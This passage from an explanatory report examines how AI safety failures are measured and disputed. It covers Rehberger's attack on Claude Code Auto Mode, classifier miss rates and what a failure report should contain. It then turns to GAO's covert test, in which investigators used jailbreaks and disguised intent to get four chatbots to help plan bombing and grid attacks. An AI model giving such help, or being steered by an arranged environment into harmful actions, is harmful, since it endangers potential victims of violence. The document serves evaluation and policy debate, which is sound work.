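It is hard to tell how much of the result is due to Auto Mode. With its protection switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. The drop to none with Auto Mode on could easily be luck, so the test mainly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks.

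The classifier did less well in Anthropic's other tests. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who saw the same commands as permission prompts stopped 13.6%. Auto Mode can therefore be much safer than having a tired person approve commands and still let some attacks through.

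The attacks may also differ in kind. Willison (2026) first reported the finding as an attack that Rehberger claimed works 80% of the time, then added a reader's correction that Claude never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website, unlike in a classic prompt injection. Instead, the attacker had arranged the surroundings so that Claude's own reasonable steps led to harm. A test that uses only hidden instructions could miss this weakness no matter how many times someone ran it.

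Rehberger's test doesn't show how often ordinary users will face such an attack. He told readers that his results were "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

In a few of his runs, Claude also noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but Auto Mode blocked the command. No success rate would have revealed this. One transcript is enough to show that it can happen, and an engineer can start working on the problem without knowing how often it occurs.

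Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called Auto Mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". In its reply, Anthropic didn't dispute his numbers, and it claimed less for Auto Mode than Wu had in July, though Anthropic's announcement had warned that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk. Rehberger advises running coding agents in an isolated environment with limited internet access, which would help regardless of which percentage is closer to the truth.

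### What a report should contain

A company can check a report much faster if the tester recorded the right details during the test. Most take a minute to write down and can't be reconstructed a month later.

| What to include | What the company can check with it |
|---|---|
| Date and time, product, model and version, app or API, conversation identifiers | Which system answered, and which safeguards were active |
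| Account settings, custom instructions, memory and connected tools | Whether the failure depends on one person's set-up |
| The full transcript from the first message, including refusals | Whether the tester led the model to the answer |
| All tries and successes, including other wordings the tester gave up on | The success rate, and how far selection has inflated it |
| The rule for counting a success, fixed before the final runs | Whether both sides are counting the same thing |
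| Who judged the answer, and what they know about the subject | Whether the answer is correct or only convincing |
| The same request put to a search engine or a weaker model | Whether there is any uplift |
| Who could be hurt and how, with a harmless demonstration | How severe the problem is |

The write-up of *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test of prompt injection against coding agents, is a good example of the style. It reports the version and date, the tools the agent had, and that a protective prompt was switched on. It lists 45 samples, 35 with an attack and ten harmless, and reports that one model got a full analysis while another got only a five-sample check. From these details, a reader can see that zero false alarms on ten harmless samples is encouraging but far from conclusive.

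Few members of the public will fill in every row, and a company shouldn't require them to. Someone whose friend has just been encouraged to self-harm by a chatbot has one transcript and no baseline to compare it with. The company has the logs, the model and the staff to fill in the rest, so a date and a complete conversation should be enough for it to start investigating. A researcher who publishes a percentage should meet a higher standard, and should at least give the number of tries beside it.

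### What a company should disclose when it rejects one

A company's statement that it could not reproduce a failure means little without the number of attempts. A company that rejects a report should tell the researcher which version it tested, with which settings and safeguards, how many times it tried and how many times the failure occurred. It should also disclose any filter change it made between receiving the report and testing it, because the report may have been correct before the change.

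A company that disputes a finding should also give its actual reason. It may believe that the event didn't happen, that the answer was wrong, that it was right but available elsewhere, or that the product behaved as intended. Each reason needs different support. When Anthropic claimed that other models could match Amazon's results, it named some of the models it had tried. Its reply to Pliny would have been easier to assess if it had said which screenshots came from another model and which model that was. A company that claims there is no uplift should name the baseline and say whether it tried the same technique on harder tasks.

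If the product is working as designed, the company should give its customers the same explanation it gave the researcher. People who read that Auto Mode had a 0% failure rate also needed to know, in the same place, that Anthropic doesn't treat it as a security guarantee.

Some of this can't be public, because explaining exactly why a dangerous answer was wrong could help a criminal correct it. A company can still publish the counts, the version and the type of reason, and show the rest to an outside expert whom the researcher also accepts.

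## What did the US congressional watchdog's covert test of four chatbots establish?

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots gave its investigators information that could help someone plan a violent attack. The investigators tested each chatbot only once, but they had experts check the answers, which few private testers can do.

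Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO began the audit in December 2025 and ran the tests in spring 2026. It released its 61-page report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November.

### How GAO ran the test

GAO used surveys and web traffic data to choose four widely used American chatbots. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned the chatbots to two scenarios. Two chatbots were tested with an attacker who wants to kill many people with an explosive device, and the other two with an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. The investigators posed as ordinary users, and the companies didn't know about the test. Homeland Security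 News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that the investigators used the versions ordinary customers had at the time, which were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4, Grok 4 and models from the GPT-5 series.

All four chatbots refused at first. The investigators then used jailbreaks, and within 12 hours of testing they had enough information from each chatbot for a plan. GAO withheld its prompts, the dangerous details and which chatbot had contributed to which plan.

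The investigators also met safeguards other than refusals. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Neither measure stopped the investigators from getting what they wanted. A late suspension might still help in a real case if the company also alerted the police.

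### Would the plans have worked?

GAO judged the plans "largely viable" after doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had examined the instructions for an explosive and confirmed it would detonate. Experts also told GAO that the planned attack on the grid would have had an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). These checks are much better evidence than a screenshot of a confident answer, since jailbroken models can write convincing nonsense.

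The plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date on which the expected event wasn't taking place. Walsh told Cybernews that the two plans for explosives were "free of hallucinations". The wrong date seems to contradict this, because apparently only those two plans gave exact dates. He may have meant only the instructions for the device.

GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. It didn't test every instruction, and it changed some of its checks for safety reasons.

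The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from, and GAO referred it to the report's section on methods. OpenAI's question is fair because the failure is serious if a chatbot supplied the instructions for the device, but the chatbot contributed little if it supplied only the map. GAO could settle this by showing the companies, or an independent expert, a copy of each plan with the source of every detail marked.

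### Three bad answers out of 325

Walsh told FedScoop that one company had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. Its staff said that about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and the rest had been redirected towards something safer. Walsh didn't name the company, but it was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI concluded that three responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the answers broke OpenAI's rules, and the investigators still got usable information.

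The three bad answers may have contained the crucial parts of the plan. Alternatively, much of the plan may have come from answers that were acceptable individually, as when Pliny the Liberator asked Fable 5 for information in harmless-looking pieces. In the second case, counting bad answers measures the failure poorly, because the danger comes from the whole conversation. OpenAI's rules account for this by requiring its models to refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another conversation.

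An investigator who hides the purpose of a request removes much of that context. Walsh thinks current technology can't determine the motive behind a question. In a letter to GAO quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, though it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings.

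Anthropic also asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had a good reason to keep its prompts from the public, but that reason doesn't apply to a company that has to fix the failure.

One success against each product is enough to establish GAO's main finding, that a persistent user could get past the safeguards of all four in spring 2026. It doesn't establish that anyone could do so in 12 hours, and GAO noted that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. Paul Rosenzweig, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, found the report alarming but not unexpected, because people so often get round AI safeguards, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

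The finding also concerns conventional bombing, which the companies' strictest rules largely leave out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't cover conventional bombs, and the companies' jailbreak bounties concentrate on biology and hacking. A private researcher who had obtained a bombing plan from a chatbot would probably have earned no bounty.

### Which chatbot did worst?

The test can't show how the chatbots compare or how often such attempts would succeed. Anthropic objected that the chatbots had faced different scenarios, so their results weren't comparable. GAO agreed, and also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. Even if all four tests had been repeats of the same test, four successes in four tries would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 51%.

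Comparing chatbots requires giving each one the same tasks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this in November and December 2025, testing ten chatbots on 18 scenarios involving violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases. This large difference matters for someone who gives up when a chatbot refuses, but GAO's investigators persisted and got what they needed from Claude too.

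### Weeks of work in a few hours

Anthropic also objected that GAO couldn't measure uplift because it had no baseline for what its investigators could have found without a chatbot. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

GAO still claimed that the chatbots had helped complete in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months, though it wrote that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet. It added that the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up.

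GAO may well be right that a chatbot speeds up planning, since it can collect scattered facts, adapt them to one place and answer follow-up questions. Speed could also matter for an attack, because longer planning gives the attacker more time to change their mind and gives their family or the police more time to notice. But the "weeks or months" are GAO's estimate, and nobody timed them. The comparison is also fair only if both figures include the same work, such as the investigators' use of outside sources.

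GAO could run a proper comparison without much difficulty. It could give one group of investigators a chatbot and another only a search engine, assign both the same scenario, and ask experts to grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the search group took 15 hours to produce plans as good as those the chatbot group produced in 10, the chatbot would have helped only a little, but if it took 200 hours, GAO's estimate would look sound. Inexperienced volunteers would make the test more informative, because professional investigators already know how to research an attack.

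Actualno reports that GAO cited two attacks in which AI had reportedly played a part: a bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. These cases indicate that attackers use AI tools, but they can't replace GAO's test because the attackers might have carried out the attacks without them.

A separate GAO study may address the question more directly. In March 2026 Representative August Pfluger asked GAO what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorism (Pfluger, 2026). MeriTalk reported that GAO had accepted the request but was waiting for available staff.

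### Usage policies and paid accounts

Google told GAO that it takes the work very seriously and expects users to follow its policy against using Gemini to enable dangerous activities. The policy gives Google grounds to close an account, but it won't deter someone planning a mass killing.

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which develops Grok, answered more specifically that it doesn't moderate all accounts in the same way and considers paid American accounts, which GAO used, less risky than free or foreign ones. This limits the finding, because Grok might have been stricter with a free account. The policy makes some sense, since a payment card makes a user easier to identify. But if paying customers face weaker safeguards, an attacker can avoid the stronger ones by buying a subscription, and being identifiable won't deter someone who doesn't expect to survive the attack.

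Anthropic said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. That is a sensible design, but in GAO's test all the layers together didn't prevent Claude from giving the investigators usable information. *A Weak First Lock* argues that how much a chatbot's failure matters depends on society's other defences against an attack, most of which it considers unfinished.

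### Does it matter that newer models refuse?

All four companies said that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI offered the most evidence. It sent the requests behind the 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, which it had since released. The newer model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. In Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson calls the finding "concerning" but stresses that the test took place months earlier on an older version.

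Retesting the reported prompts is the right way to start, and if OpenAI's account is accurate, Astra passed. But only OpenAI ran the retest, and GAO didn't verify it. The retest also used a fixed script, so it can't show whether a person who adapts to Astra's refusals would still succeed. GAO's investigators wrote each message after reading ChatGPT's last answer, so if Astra had refused the 40th request, they would have written a different 41st.

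GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* had already mentioned researchers who claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon. Newer safeguards may still be considerably stronger, but the British institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 showed that improvements can make an attack harder without making it impossible.

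The older models are still available, as Hassan pointed out in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). A company could address this by withdrawing the versions GAO tested or adding the new safeguards to them.

Accepting the companies' answer would also mean that no slow, careful test could ever count against them, because a newer model would be enough to dismiss its findings. GAO published its report about half a year after its tests, and by then every company had something newer to point to.

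GAO's report describes the technology as potentially dangerous "in its current state", but its tests can't prove that the models of November 2026 have the same weakness, because GAO ran them before those models existed. The simplest way to find out would be to give the same investigators 12 hours with each current model and let them change their approach as they went. By December, neither GAO nor the companies appeared to have published such a test.

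### Plans in Congress

GAO made no recommendations because it normally addresses them to government agencies, and the chatbots it tested were private products. Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in January 2027, and she has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI safety.

On 24 November she told NHPR that she wants a law to bar companies from releasing a model until it is clear that their safeguards would prevent the kind of misuse GAO found. She also wants companies to report people who attempt such misuse to the police. GAO's findings support the case for testing before release, but no developer could guarantee that a determined expert will never get past its safeguards, so her rule, taken literally, could block every new model. A workable law would have to define how much resistance is enough, for example by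 setting how many hours a model must withstand skilled testers on an agreed set of scenarios.

The reporting rule could help when a refusal only leads an attacker to reword the request. It would also put some innocent people under suspicion, since novelists and security researchers also ask about attacks, as GAO's investigators did in this test.

Hassan expects Democrats in Congress to combine the work of several committees into a single AI package. The package would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Hassan says Trump would rather move fast on AI than regulate it.
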